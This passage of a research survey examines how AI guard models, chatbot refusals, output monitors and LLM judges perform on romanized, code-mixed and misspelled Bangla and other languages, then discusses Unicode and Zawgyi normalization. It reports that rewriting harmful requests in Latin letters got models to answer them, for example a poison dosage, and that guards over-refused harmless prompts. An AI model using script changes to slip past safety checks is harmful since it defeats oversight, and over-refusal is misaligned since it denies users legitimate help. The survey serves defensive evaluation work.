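*BanglaVeilGuard* tested a simpler guard on 354 prompts in six forms. The guard estimates risk from short sequences of letters and words, with the help of some automatically standardized versions of the text. Its training data covered all six forms but contained only 1,664 prompts. The guard refuses requests that seem unsafe and holds back uncertain cases, so the chatbot answers neither.

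The guard missed 11.5% of the unsafe prompts, compared with 44.8% for Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B and 58.3% for NVIDIA's Nemotron guard. Its false alarm rate was 20.0%, between Qwen3Guard's 13.3% and Nemotron's 35.6%. The paper doesn't break the two rivals' results down by written form. It does so for its own guard when placed in front of a small chatbot, TigerLLM-1B, and the published percentages correspond to these counts:

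| Form | Unsafe prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard Bangla script | 3 of 41 | 10 of 30 |
| Romanized | 3 of 41 | 8 of 30 |
| Romanized, with English words | 2 of 16 | 5 of 15 |
| Bangla script, with English words | 3 of 23 | 6 of 17 |
| Misspelled Bangla script | 4 of 41 | 13 of 30 |
| Regional dialect | 3 of 42 | 17 of 28 |

The chatbot alone refused 2.2% of harmless prompts and answered 92.7% of unsafe ones, so nearly all the refusals came from the guard. The guard did as well on romanized text as on standard script, which supports training on several forms. But a program generated the romanized prompts by rule for both training and testing, so the result has the same weakness as BanglaShield's.

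In total, users would have been refused on 59 of 150 harmless prompts (39.3%), about twice the guard's official false alarm rate, which excludes prompts it only held back. Dialect prompts did worst, but their subject matter may have caused some of the refusals, because they came from a dataset of regional hate speech and not from the source used for the other five forms.

### Evidence from other languages

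Few studies of guard models in other languages separate the results by written form. The most useful exception concerns spelling. In *Bielik Guard*, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) trained a pair of Polish classifiers of the same name on real prompts and social media posts labelled by more than 1,500 volunteers. They then altered the test texts in 15 ways, for example by changing the marks on Polish letters, swapping characters and adding or removing spaces.

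When spelling was altered, the larger model's F1 fell from 0.791 to 0.694. The share of harm labels it missed rose from 16.5% to 31.4%, while its false alarm rate stayed close to 3%. The results combine all 15 changes, so they don't show how much of the loss came from ordinary users' habits, such as leaving off the marks, and how much came from changes that look more like deliberate disguise.

Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, checked Qwen3Guard on a different task, deciding whether a chatbot's answer was a refusal. It agreed with human judges on 87.5% to 95.0% of answers in standard Arabic, two dialects and misspelled Arabic, but on only 77.5% in Arabizi. The difference may be real, but the sample was small, with 300 answers in total and perhaps 40 in Arabizi (31 correct out of 40 would give 77.5%).

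*Indi-RomCoM* (2026) tested general-purpose models on instructions that mix English with romanized Indian languages, including Hindi, Tamil, Bengali and Gujarati. Most scored below 50% at detecting toxic text. Across all the tasks, most of the drop in scores appeared with light mixing. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 68.7% in English, 63.4% at the lowest level of mixing and 61.2% at the highest.

The main contrary evidence comes from Urdu. *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026) found that models' labels were more stable on romanized Urdu, and on romanized Urdu mixed with English, than on Urdu in its native script. The researchers suggest that this is because romanized Urdu shares more words and tokens with English, which models handle best. The finding is weak evidence against the Bangla results, because the study had only one dataset for each romanized form, the mixed dataset was labeled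 for emotion instead of harm, and a model can be consistently wrong. Still, romanization may do less damage in some languages than in others, and a paired test in Urdu would help settle the question.

### What a long list of languages leaves out

Developers usually describe a guard's coverage by counting languages. *CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025) lists eight languages for Llama Guard 3, 17 for PolyGuard, 29 for DuoGuard and 100 for its own guard. These counts don't show which scripts or spellings a guard can handle.

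CREST covers 100 languages by training on 13 and relying on their similarities to the rest. To choose the 13, Bansal and Mishra machine-translated a set of prompts into all 100 languages and ran them through XLM-R, the multilingual model on which CREST is built. They averaged the results into a single point for each language, sorted the points into eight groups and chose one or two languages from each. If a language is written in two scripts, this method can't represent them separately, because each language gets only one point. Their main tests outside English also use machine translations, which are normally in a language's standard form.

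Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) claims support for 119 languages and dialects. Chinese and English make up 48.5% of the training data, and 11 other named languages make up most of the rest. All remaining languages share 5.6%, or about 67,000 examples. To produce multilingual data, Qwen Team translated its original examples into 15 languages and checked the translations for unwanted mixing of languages. This check is a sensible way to catch bad translations, but it also excludes text that resembles code-mixed messages.

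Test results often group the less common languages as well. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) compares guards in ten named languages and combines the others into one score. On that score, Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B gets 86.7 in its more permissive setting, only slightly below its 88.9 in English. The same model missed 44.8% of the unsafe prompts in the six-form Bangla test. The two tests differ, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but a developer who sees only a combined score can easily miss a weak language, let alone a weak script. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) lists 133 languages in its multilingual tests, but it has a single entry for Serbian and doesn't specify which of the language's two alphabets the test uses.

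IndicGuard is the clearest example of how results for a language can leave out some of the ways people write it. Bramhecha and colleagues translated its safety data with Google Translate and report an F1 of 0.878 for prompts in Bengali, close to the 0.891 for English. They name code-mixed text as one of the challenges of Indian languages but give no separate results for it or for romanized text.

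IndicGuard scored between 0.753 (Konkani) and 0.839 (Nepali) on six languages that were not in its training data. All six are commonly written in scripts that were. On the prompts of Kabir and colleagues, its macro-F1 for safe and unsafe labels was 75.8 in Bangla script and 56.6 in romanized Bangla. Its performance therefore seems to drop less for a new language in a familiar script than for a familiar language in an unfamiliar script, although the two comparisons use different prompts.

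Bramhecha and colleagues also report a false alarm rate of 0.00% on XSTest, a set of prompts designed to expose excessive caution. The other percentages in the same table suggest that only one of the 450 prompts tested was counted as safe, so the rate is probably based on a single prompt and is very weak evidence. In the Bangla test, IndicGuard flagged 10.6% of the safe prompts in native script.

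## Refusals, answers and the monitors that read answers

A harmful request that gets past a guard model still has to get past the chatbot's own refusal training, but the same change in how it is written can defeat both. In one of Kabir and colleagues' Bangla tests, a user asked how much poison it takes to kill a fox in the garden. GPT-4.1 mini refused in Bangla script and in the code-mixed version, but it answered the romanized version with a specific quantity and offered more detail if the user named the poison. It also refused to write misinformation about a political candidate when asked in Bangla script, but wrote it when the same request was in Latin letters.

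GPT-4.1 mini must have understood these romanized requests fairly well to answer them. Models learn to read a language from huge amounts of general text but learn to refuse from far fewer examples, which may be why GPT-4.1 mini's refusals didn't carry over to Latin letters. *Script Gap* describes a similar split in a task with no harmful requests. Models' written reasoning captured the symptoms in romanized health messages, but their decisions about those messages were less reliable. *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations* (Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) found that three small models gave harmful answers more often to code-mixed prompts, and that words signaling harm tended to have less influence on those answers.

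A model can also look safe because it misunderstood the prompt. Romanized Bangla loses distinctions that the Bangla alphabet keeps, such as vowel length and the difference between several consonants that people all write as *s*. Kabir and colleagues suspect that this ambiguity is why models sometimes answered a different question from the one in the prompt. A test that counts only harmful answers will record an irrelevant reply to a harmful request as a success. But ordinary questions in romanized Bangla would confuse the model just as much, and a newer version that reads romanized text better could lose this apparent safety.

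### Answers to the same Bangla prompts in three forms

Kabir and colleagues also had their six language models answer the 1,351 unsafe prompts in all three forms, which produced 24,318 answers. Two other language models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, separately judged each answer. They recorded whether the chatbot had complied, how much help it had given on a scale from 0 to 3, and whether its behavior suited the prompt. If they disagreed on any of these, a third model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, decided after seeing both judgments.

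The appropriate response was a useful answer to an offensive prompt, and a refusal or something equally safe for a harmful or severe one. On average, the models responded appropriately to 78.3% of the prompts in Bangla script, 77.0% in code-mixed form and 68.0% in romanized form. With romanization, the rate fell by only 3.2 points for Gemma 4 but by 19.4 for Command A+. On severe prompts alone, GPT-4.1 mini's rate fell from 68.3% to 51.9%.

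Average compliance with harmful and severe prompts hardly changed, at 35.8% in Bangla script and 34.0% in romanized form. That average hides large movements in opposite directions:

| Model | Complied with harmful or severe prompts, Bangla script | Same, romanized | Appropriate answers to offensive prompts, Bangla script | Same, romanized |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 31B | 37.2% | 40.5% | 81.5% | 85.4% |
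| Llama 4 Maverick | 37.3% | 41.1% | 80.3% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 44.2% | 53.0% | 84.7% | 83.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.3% | 29.6% | 76.4% | 73.3% |
| Command A+ | 32.0% | 17.8% | 71.0% | 25.2% |
| TigerLLM | 39.8% | 21.9% | 75.8% | 32.8% |

The first four models handled offensive prompts about as well in Latin letters as in Bangla script, so they could evidently read both. Their average compliance with harmful and severe prompts rose from about 36% in Bangla script to about 41% in Latin letters. Command A+ and TigerLLM complied with those prompts little more than half as often in Latin letters, but they also failed on most of the offensive prompts, which they should have answered.

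Command A+'s results count against extra caution as an explanation for both changes, even though a model that refused everything in Latin letters would show the same pattern. As a classifier, Command A+ called 87.8% of the romanized unsafe prompts safe. When answering harmful and severe romanized prompts, it responded inappropriately to about 31% but complied with only 17.8%. At least 13% of these answers were therefore neither help nor a proper refusal, as one would expect if the model had misread the question.

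The compliance figures are better for comparing models and forms than for judging how much harm got through. In Bangla script, the six models responded inappropriately to about 22% of harmful and severe prompts, but the judges recorded compliance on 35.8%, so at least 14% of the answers must have counted as both compliant and appropriate. Kabir and colleagues note that a judge sometimes marked an answer as compliant but gave it 0 for the amount of help. Fewer answers, between 5% and 22%, gave material or direct help.

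Romanization also affected some kinds of request more than others. On prompts from MultiJail, a collection first written in English, the share of appropriate responses fell from 83.3% in Bangla script to 64.0% in Latin letters. On the 108 prompts from BanglaSafe, which are based on Bangladeshi court records and news reports, the share was low in both scripts, at 53.9% and 53.1%. Better reading of romanized text would therefore probably not help much with prompts about these local crimes.

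### A model's own label as a filter

One safeguard that takes little extra work is to have the chatbot label each request before answering and refuse those it labels "harmful" or "severe". Kabir and colleagues simulated this by combining the labels and answers they had already collected.

| Filter | Compliance, Bangla script | Compliance, code-mixed | Compliance, romanized |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
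| None | 35.8% | 36.6% | 34.0% |
| The model's own label | 30.2% | 30.5% | 29.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 27.5% | 27.8% | 19.3% |
| PolyGuard | 19.6% | 19.2% | 22.5% |
| IndicGuard | 16.5% | 16.6% | 22.6% |

Filtering prompts by the model's own label cut compliance by only about five or six points. Kabir and colleagues attribute this to the models often underrating risk, which lets most unsafe prompts through. That is only part of the explanation, because the labels would have blocked about 60% of the severe prompts in Bangla script. Since the filter removed less than a sixth of all compliance, the model would probably have refused many of the blocked prompts anyway. A second check helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first, and here both depended on how the same model interpreted the same text.

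Separate guards did better, though romanization weakened the two best ones. IndicGuard reduced compliance by 54% in Bangla script and by 34% in romanized form. PolyGuard and IndicGuard also blocked more than 60% of the offensive prompts in Bangla script, compared with 26% for the models' own labels, so part of their advantage came from blocking more prompts overall.

Changing the chatbot made more difference than adding the self-check. Without any filter, Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with 24.3% of the harmful and severe prompts in Bangla script. The other five models each complied with at least 27.4%, even after filtering by their own labels.

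### Lower attack success on harmless tasks

In one set of results, romanization seems to make models safer. *IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested 12 models with attack prompts in 12 South Asian languages. The attacks' average success rate was 0.755 in native script, 0.416 in romanized form and 0.488 when native and romanized lines alternated. Romanization lowered the rate in every language, from 0.800 to 0.369 in Urdu and from 0.679 to 0.448 in Tamil.

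However, the tasks inside these prompts were harmless ones from Wikipedia, to which Pattnayak and Chowdhuri added attack instructions. The model had to reply in JSON, a structured text format, with a decision to comply, refuse or abstain and a short justification. A decision to comply counted as a successful attack. In one of their scoring examples, the task is an Odia passage about how a door helps protect a house. The model returned a decision to comply with the irrelevant justification that the text provides geographical and population details, and the researchers scored this as a successful attack.

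A lower rate on romanized prompts therefore means that models less often agreed to do something harmless. It may indicate that they are less susceptible to the attack instructions, but it doesn't show whether they would answer a harmful request in Latin letters. The dataset also has 1,800 harmful requests without attack instructions, but the comparison of scripts doesn't use them. The paper describes one such request, about making a bomb, that several models answered unsafely in Odia script and often refused in romanized form. One example can't establish a pattern, but it is a reason to compare scripts on all the harmful requests.

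The reply format also had a large effect on the results. In the JSON test, Llama 3.3 70B refused 91.7% of the plain harmless tasks but had an attack success rate of 97.8%. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri attribute most of the refusals in this test to the required format. In a second test, the models could reply in ordinary text, and any reply without a refusal counted as a successful attack. Success rates ranged from 93.4% to 100%.

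They counted replies that broke the JSON format as abstentions, so that formatting errors would not inflate the attack's success rate. The rule is sensible for that purpose, but when romanized text leaves a model unable to produce a valid reply, the failure doesn't count as a successful attack. As with Command A+, a model can then look safe because it failed to process the text.

The published figures also don't show how abstentions are counted in the success rate. Sarvam 1 Base, a model built for Indian languages, gave valid JSON 18.6% of the time and abstained 84.9% of the time, but had an attack success rate of 95.9%. These can't all be percentages of the same replies, so the success rate probably excludes abstentions. If so, the native and romanized rates could be calculated from quite different sets of replies. Interpreting the drop would require abstention rates for each script and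 a separate test of whether the models understood the tasks.

### Separating the model, the request and the language

A raw rate of unsafe answers can reflect a mix of causes: a model that is poor at refusing, requests that are hard to recognize as harmful, and trouble caused by the language itself. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) separated these causes with item response theory, which educational testers use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions together. They gave 61 model configurations 315 harmful prompts from MultiJail in ten languages, running each prompt ten times in each language, and collected about 1.9 million answers.

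Their formula gives the probability that model *j* responds safely to prompt *i* in language *L*:

P(safe) = σ(αᵢ[(θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL)])

The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The other terms are:

| Term | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| θⱼ | How reliably the model responds safely in English |
| δⱼL | How much safer or less safe this model is in language *L* |
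| βᵢ | How hard it is to respond safely to the prompt in English |
| γL | Extra difficulty that language *L* adds to all prompts |
| τᵢL | Extra difficulty for this particular prompt in language *L* |
| αᵢ | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones |

The three terms with an *L* are zero in English. For example, suppose α = 1, a model has θ = 1.5 and a prompt has β = −0.5. In English, the probability of a safe response is σ(2), or 88%. In a language with δ = −0.2 and γ = 0.3, it is σ(1.5), or 82%. If the prompt also has τ = 3 in that language, the probability drops to σ(−1.5), or 18%.

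Several combinations of δ, γ and τ could fit the same answers, so the method needs further assumptions. Zhang and colleagues chose 40 prompts that behaved similarly across languages and assumed τ was close to zero for these prompts. For the rest, they used a statistical assumption that pushes τ toward zero unless the data strongly support a larger value.

A large τ can come from a mistranslated prompt rather than a weakness in the models. The highest values came from a prompt about hot-wiring a car, whose Bengali version asks how to warm one up. Zhang and colleagues found six severe mistranslations among the prompts with extreme values. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the overall variation in τ, but it could badly distort the results for individual prompts.

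Surprisingly, 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English: all 16 from Grok, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. Most models appear in several configurations that differ only in how randomly they choose words, so the 22 represent fewer than 22 models. When the researchers repeated the analysis with one configuration per model, six of 16 were least safe in English. On a second collection of prompts, 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English, with fewer from Grok and more from GPT.

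To see whether Grok seemed safer in other languages because it failed to understand them, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini look for signs of incomprehension in its answers:

| Language | Answers showing incomprehension | Unsafe answers, original rate | Unsafe answers, corrected rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 0.6% | 22.0% | 22.3% |
| Javanese | 4.0% | 15.4% | 16.1% |
| Swahili | 1.8% | 14.7% | 15.0% |
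| Bengali | 0.7% | 12.3% | 12.5% |

An answer counted as incomprehension if Grok said it couldn't read the prompt, asked for a translation or replied with something unrelated. Removing these answers changed the rates by less than one percentage point, so obvious incomprehension can't explain the gap. The check would miss subtler cases, because a refusal counted as genuine even if Grok had understood only one alarming word. The researchers ran the full check only on Grok, the one model family they suspected of incomprehension.

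The study compares languages, not written forms, and doesn't include romanized versions of its Bengali prompts. Researchers could apply the same formula to several forms of one language by letting *L* stand for the form. The result would still be misleading for a model like Command A+, because its drop in compliance on romanized Bangla would raise its estimated safety. The offensive prompts in the Bangla test helped reveal that problem because they called for answers, so a model couldn't do well on them by failing to understand.

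### Output monitors

An output monitor might catch a harmful answer to a request that the guard and the chatbot both misjudged. Its text is easier to read than the guard's if the chatbot answers a romanized question in standard script or in English, but just as hard if the answer is romanized too. How much the monitor helps therefore depends partly on the written form of the chatbots' answers, which Kabir and colleagues don't report.

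Very few studies have tested output monitors directly on romanized or mixed answers. The closest is a small Arabic test by Zbib and colleagues, in which Qwen3Guard was worst at recognizing refusals in Arabizi. That test didn't measure whether Qwen3Guard could find harmful content. *PolyGuard* (2025), which introduced the guard of the same name, compares moderation models on text that switches between languages. On one dataset, every model except Llama Guard 3 did considerably worse when languages were mixed. On another, mixed text was easier than fully translated text but still harder than English. These results give some reason to expect trouble with mixed answers, but they don't cover romanization.

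*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a monitor that checks an answer while the chatbot is still writing it. No training example mixes languages, and the monitor's developers acknowledge that it covers such code-mixed text only partly. The English examples have labels showing where the harmful part of an answer begins, but examples in other languages have only one label for the whole answer. The monitor was therefore trained to treat unsafe answers in those languages as unsafe from the first token, even when they opened harmlessly. This gives it less chance to learn which words in those languages make an answer harmful.

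HaloGuard also needs at least three tokens before it can flag anything in a language other than English. Depending on the tokenizer, three tokens can be a single letter in one script and several words in another. A token minimum may therefore let a monitor flag two written forms of the same answer at very different points.

### Automatic scores that pass failed text

There is more evidence on whether software can judge the quality of romanized text. Sharma and colleagues scored their four models' romanized versions of English exchanges by comparing each romanized response with the English original. They used BGE-M3, a model that measures how similar two texts are in meaning, and BERTScore, which compares them token by token.

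Some of the worst failures received the highest scores. When Qwen3.5-35B returned the English text unchanged instead of producing Telugu, it scored 1.000 on both measures, while its attempts at romanized Telugu averaged 0.67. Responses from other models that contained whole paragraphs in native script still scored 0.80 to 0.84 on BGE-M3, and some Qwen responses that repeated the same words over and over scored as high as 0.72. For Qwen's responses, BERTScore correlated at 0.955 with the share of English words that remained, so it mostly reflected how much English the model had left.

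Sharma and colleagues gave a score of zero to every response that was empty, copied, repetitive or in the wrong script. With these zeros included, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.630 on Telugu. The researchers write that leaving out the failures would have raised its average to about 0.82, although their own counts give about 0.76. Either average would have hidden the 25 failures among its 142 responses.

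They also had native speakers, one per language, rate 72 responses on a 12-point scale. GPT-5.5 averaged 10.73 and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 9.30, while their average BGE-M3 scores differed by only 0.004. The paper calls this a 357-fold underestimate, but that figure divides points on a 12-point scale by points on a scale with a maximum of 1. As a share of each scale, the gap in human ratings is about 30 times the BGE-M3 gap. The samples also differ, because the BGE-M3 averages cover all the responses, whereas the researchers chose many of the 72 because something had gone wrong. If the 72 were evenly divided, each model had only about 18 rated responses.

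These tests measure quality, not safety, but they are relevant to any monitor that flags answers for resembling known harmful text. If the known examples are in English, a romanized answer will probably score lower than an English one with the same content, and the monitor will be more likely to miss it.

### How reliable are model judges?

Much of the evidence about refusals depends on language models that judge other models' answers. If a judge reads one written form badly, a change in its scores may reflect its own mistakes. Researchers usually check a judge by comparing its labels with those of people or other judges. Simple agreement can be misleading when most answers have the same label, so many studies report Cohen's kappa:

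κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kabir and colleagues' two judges agreed 81.9% of the time on whether behavior was appropriate. Their kappa was only 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Those figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 59% of answers. The judges agreed just 48.2% of the time on whether the chatbot had complied.

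Other studies found better agreement between judges and people. In Zhang and colleagues' study, two human evaluators agreed with the judge, GPT-5.2, on 93.2% and 96.6% of 300 answers, with kappas of 0.80 and 0.83. Native speakers helped with the Chinese, Thai and Bengali answers, but the evaluators relied on Google Translate for other languages they couldn't read, so they may have missed details lost in translation. *IndicSafe* (2026), a study of safety in South Asian languages, reports a kappa of about 0.64 between GPT-4o and bilingual reviewers.

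*IndicJR* used fixed rules instead of a model judge and reports a kappa of 0.68. Its main text presents this as agreement between the rules and people, but its appendix describes it as agreement between two human annotators. The caption to the per-language results describes the values as "constrained to match reported aggregates", so they don't look like independent measurements.

Judges' agreement with people can vary widely between languages. *TukaBench* (2026), which tests models in African languages, found that judges agreed with people 80% of the time in Swahili but less than 60% in Yorùbá and Igbo. All three use Latin letters, so a familiar alphabet doesn't guarantee a reliable judge. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash judged a one-sentence estimate of someone's credit score safe in English but unsafe in Hindi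 translation. The English verdict was the mistake. A human annotator agreed with the Hindi one because the answer gave the score without an explanation or a warning.

Developers can easily overlook such differences if they validate a judge only in English. The review *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a study that cited GPT-4's roughly 85% agreement with people on an English benchmark as evidence that its own judge was reliable. The most direct warning about romanized text comes from Sharma and colleagues, who found that Claude Opus 4.8's scores differed from those of native speakers by an average of about four points out of 12. The model gave 10.4 to one response that a native speaker rated 3.

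In the Bangla answer test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made the final decision whenever the judges disagreed, which happened in 70.6% of cases, so the results depend heavily on that one model. It comes from the same company as Claude Haiku 4.5, the chatbot with the best results, and Zhang and colleagues cite earlier findings that judges can be biased when they judge models from their own family. Such a bias could affect the ranking of the chatbots, but it wouldn't explain why all six did worse on romanized prompts.

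Random judging errors wouldn't explain that drop either, because errors equally common in every form tend to make differences look smaller. The judges could have created part of the drop only if they were harsher or less accurate on romanized exchanges. Kabir and colleagues don't report comparing the judges with Bangla-speaking reviewers, and their agreement figures combine all three forms. Having Bangla speakers score a sample of answers in each form would show how much of the ten-point drop came from the chatbots.

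## Converting text to one form before it is classified

Word lists, classifiers, guards and output monitors all tend to do worse on written forms that their developers left out. Developers can retrain each system on every form, or they can convert text to a standard form before it reaches the systems. A single converter can serve all of a company's systems, including word lists, which can't learn new spellings. But its mistakes also reach every system, and many of them affect people who were writing normally.

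### What Unicode normalization merges

The mildest conversion is Unicode's own. The Unicode Consortium defines four normalization forms, and W3C recommends one of them, NFC, for all web content. It works in three steps:

1. Split every combined character into its parts, so that Ç becomes a C and a cedilla.
2. Put the marks on each letter into a fixed order.
3. Rejoin the parts wherever Unicode has a single code point for the result.

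Unicode exempts some letters from the third step, including the Hindi letter ज़, so NFC always produces two code points for ज़, even if the writer's keyboard produced one. A word list must therefore go through the same normalization as the posts, or an entry typed with the single code point will never match.

A second form, NFKC, also replaces characters that Unicode treats as variants of plainer ones, such as superscripts and the wide Latin letters used in East Asian text.

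| Original text | After NFC | After NFKC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C followed by a separate cedilla | Ç | Ç |
| ﬁ as a single character | ﬁ | fi |
| Ａ (wide letter) | Ａ | A |
| 2⁵ | 2⁵ | 25 |
| *jaruri*, *zaroori* | unchanged | unchanged |
| Arabic yeh, Persian yeh | unchanged | unchanged |
| "Road" in Zawgyi | unchanged | unchanged |

NFKC can undo some disguises, such as a banned word in wide letters, but it also loses information, for example by turning 2⁵ into 25. The Unicode Consortium warns developers not to apply it blindly to arbitrary text. A filter can avoid most of the damage by normalizing a copy and leaving the original for readers. The Consortium's standard for identifiers, such as the names in a computer program, similarly separates the format for display from the format for comparison.

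None of the four Unicode normalization forms standardizes romanized spelling, because they all leave unaccented Latin letters unchanged. They can't convert Zawgyi either, because every code point in Zawgyi text is a valid Unicode character and nothing marks that the writer meant a different one. They also keep Arabic and Persian yeh as separate characters, since merging them correctly requires more information than a general-purpose rule includes.

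### Six encodings of one Arabic word

Doctor, Gutkin and colleagues (2022), in *Graphemic Normalization of the Perso-Arabic Script*, show how little NFC covers. Their example is the Arabic word for "leader", رئيس, which has a small sign called a hamza above its second letter. They list six ways to encode it:

| Code points, in order | Appearance | Conversion needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| reh, yeh with hamza, yeh, seen | standard | none |
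| reh, yeh, separate hamza, yeh, seen | identical | NFC |
| reh, alef maksura, separate hamza, yeh, seen | identical | visual |
| reh, yeh with hamza, Persian yeh, seen | identical | visual |
| reh, Persian yeh, separate hamza, yeh, seen | extra dots | reading |
| reh, Persian yeh, separate hamza, Persian yeh, seen | extra dots | reading |

A word list with only the standard encoding would miss the other five, and NFC would recover just one. The remaining four need conversions that Unicode doesn't provide. *Beyond Arabic* (2023), which describes software for this purpose, uses the same two categories. Visual normalization changes the code points but not how the text looks, while reading normalization may change a letter's shape but keeps the word and its pronunciation.

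The right conversion depends on the language. In Arabic, a converter should replace Persian yeh with Arabic yeh, but in Persian that would introduce an error. The letter waw followed by the vowel sign damma looks the same as U+06C7, a single letter used in Uyghur and Kazakh. A converter should merge the two in those languages but not in Arabic. A language identifier therefore has to run before the converter, and if it picks the wrong language, the converter can damage correct text.

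Doctor and colleagues tested normalization in eight languages, including Urdu, Sindhi, Uyghur and Malay, and found statistically significant improvements in machine translation and language models in most conditions. They didn't test safety classifiers. Normalization would probably help those too, because it replaces several rare versions of a word with one more common version.

### How the Zawgyi detector works

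Converting Zawgyi to Unicode mostly means applying fixed rules. Deciding which texts to convert is harder, but necessary because a converter damages text that is already in Unicode. Google's *Myanmar Tools* (2020), a free software library, makes this decision with a Markov model based on how often one character follows another.

Google trained the model on web pages in both encodings. For each transition from one character to the next, the model has a probability in Unicode text, Pu, and a probability in Zawgyi text, Pz. It also counts the transitions into the first character and out of the last. The score is the sum over all the transitions in the text:

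s = Σ (ln Pu − ln Pz)

A transition that is more common in Zawgyi lowers the score, and one that is more common in Unicode raises it. Suppose, for illustration, that one character follows another 20% of the time in Zawgyi but only 0.1% of the time in Unicode. That transition adds ln 0.001 − ln 0.2, or about −5.3. The detector then converts the total to a probability:

P(Zawgyi) = 1 ÷ (1 + eˢ)

The term eˢ is the probability of the whole sequence under the Unicode model divided by its probability under the Zawgyi model. If this ratio is 1, the text fits both encodings equally well and the result is 0.5.

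Carr and colleagues give the scores of two sample strings:

| Score | eˢ | P(Zawgyi) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −24.0087 | 0.000000000037 | 0.99999999996 |
| +10.6639 | about 42,800 | 0.000023 |

Their slides round these probabilities to 1.0000 and 0.0000. Most texts of reasonable length give similarly clear results, because every transition that differs between the encodings moves the total further from zero.

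Short texts have fewer transitions, so their scores can end up in the middle, but a short text can still get a clear score if it is distinctive. In its instructions for the Python version, Google scores the last three characters of the word for "road" in Zawgyi. The result is 0.999772 (a score of about −8.4), because those characters make no sense when read as Unicode.

Strings with few vowel signs or other marks, such as the slur *kalar*, can be identical in both encodings. The detector may return any value for them. This does no harm if the detector is used only to decide whether to convert, because the converter leaves these strings unchanged. Developers can identify them by checking whether the converter's output matches its input.

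A text in both encodings is a greater problem. Facebook noted that publishers in Myanmar often included a Zawgyi version and a Unicode version in the same post. If the two strings in the table above appeared together, their scores would add up to roughly −13.3. The detector would label the whole post Zawgyi with near certainty, and the converter would garble the Unicode half. Scoring each paragraph separately would usually prevent this, but the shorter strings would make the scores less certain.

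### Why handwritten rules damaged Shan and Mon

Before this model, Google and Facebook used handwritten rules to detect Zawgyi. Carr and colleagues explain that Google's rules treated characters outside the Burmese part of Unicode's Myanmar range as signs of Zawgyi, although other languages written in the script use those characters. For example, the Shan medial *w* has the same code point as one of Zawgyi's forms of medial *r*, so the converter would replace *w* with *r* throughout a correctly encoded Shan page.

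Carr and colleagues evaluated a neural network and a model based on pairs of code points for the new detector, but chose the Markov chain. Google collected text in Shan, Mon, Karen and Pali as well as Burmese, so the model learned that some sequences that are rare in Unicode Burmese are normal in other languages. The Unicode Consortium now recommends against handwritten detectors for this reason. It adds that no detector can always be right, because some strings are valid in both encodings.

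### Thresholds and base rates

The detector returns the probability that a text is Zawgyi, and the developer sets the threshold above which the text is treated as Zawgyi. Google suggests 0.05 if a person checks the result and 0.95 if conversion is automatic. Google says that fewer than 1% of Zawgyi strings go undetected at the lower threshold, and fewer than 1% of Unicode strings are wrongly flagged at the higher one. These figures depend on the test strings, so they may not hold for very short comments.

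A developer can also use both thresholds. *Knayi Myanmar Script*, a software library for Burmese text, has an option to treat anything below 0.05 as Unicode and anything above 0.95 as Zawgyi. Texts that score in between need another solution. When the encoding was uncertain and conversion would have changed the query, which was the case for roughly 3% of queries, Google Search tried both the original and the converted version. A content filter could likewise classify both versions and use the higher harm score.

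An error rate of 1% sounds small, but its effect depends on how common Zawgyi is. Suppose that 1% of texts are in Zawgyi, and that the detector catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of Unicode texts. Out of 100,000 texts, 1,000 are in Zawgyi and the detector catches 990. It also flags 990 of the 99,000 Unicode texts, so half of all conversions are wrong. The same error rates give very different results elsewhere:

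| Share of texts in Zawgyi | Correct conversions per 100,000 texts | Wrong conversions | Share of conversions that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 98,010 | 10 | 0.01% |
| 50% | 49,500 | 500 | 1% |
| 10% | 9,900 | 900 | 8% |
| 1% | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 999 | 91% |

Almost all of Google's search queries from mid-2017 that the detector could clearly identify were in Zawgyi, which puts them close to the top row. If Zawgyi has since fallen to 1% of texts, the converter now garbles as many texts as it repairs. Below 1%, a classifier would read more texts correctly without the converter. Some wrong conversions would be harmless because the text is the same in both encodings, so the real break-even point is probably lower than 1%.

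The detector's formula doesn't take the base rate into account. It treats Zawgyi and Unicode as equally likely before looking at the text. If p is the actual share of Zawgyi texts, the corrected probability is:

P(Zawgyi) = 1 ÷ (1 + eˢ × (1 − p) ÷ p)

A detector output of 0.95 corresponds to eˢ = 1/19. With p = 1%, the corrected probability is 1 ÷ (1 + 99/19), or 16%. A developer would need a detector output of about 0.9995 to be 95% sure that a text is in Zawgyi. The three-character string above meets that threshold, so even a threshold this strict need not rule out all short texts.

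Google advises developers to adjust the threshold to their own mix of texts, ideally with a labeled sample. A threshold that worked for texts from Myanmar in 2018 may therefore be wrong now. The share of Burmese text still in Zawgyi is unknown, so a platform would have to measure it again.

### Facebook's conversion pipeline

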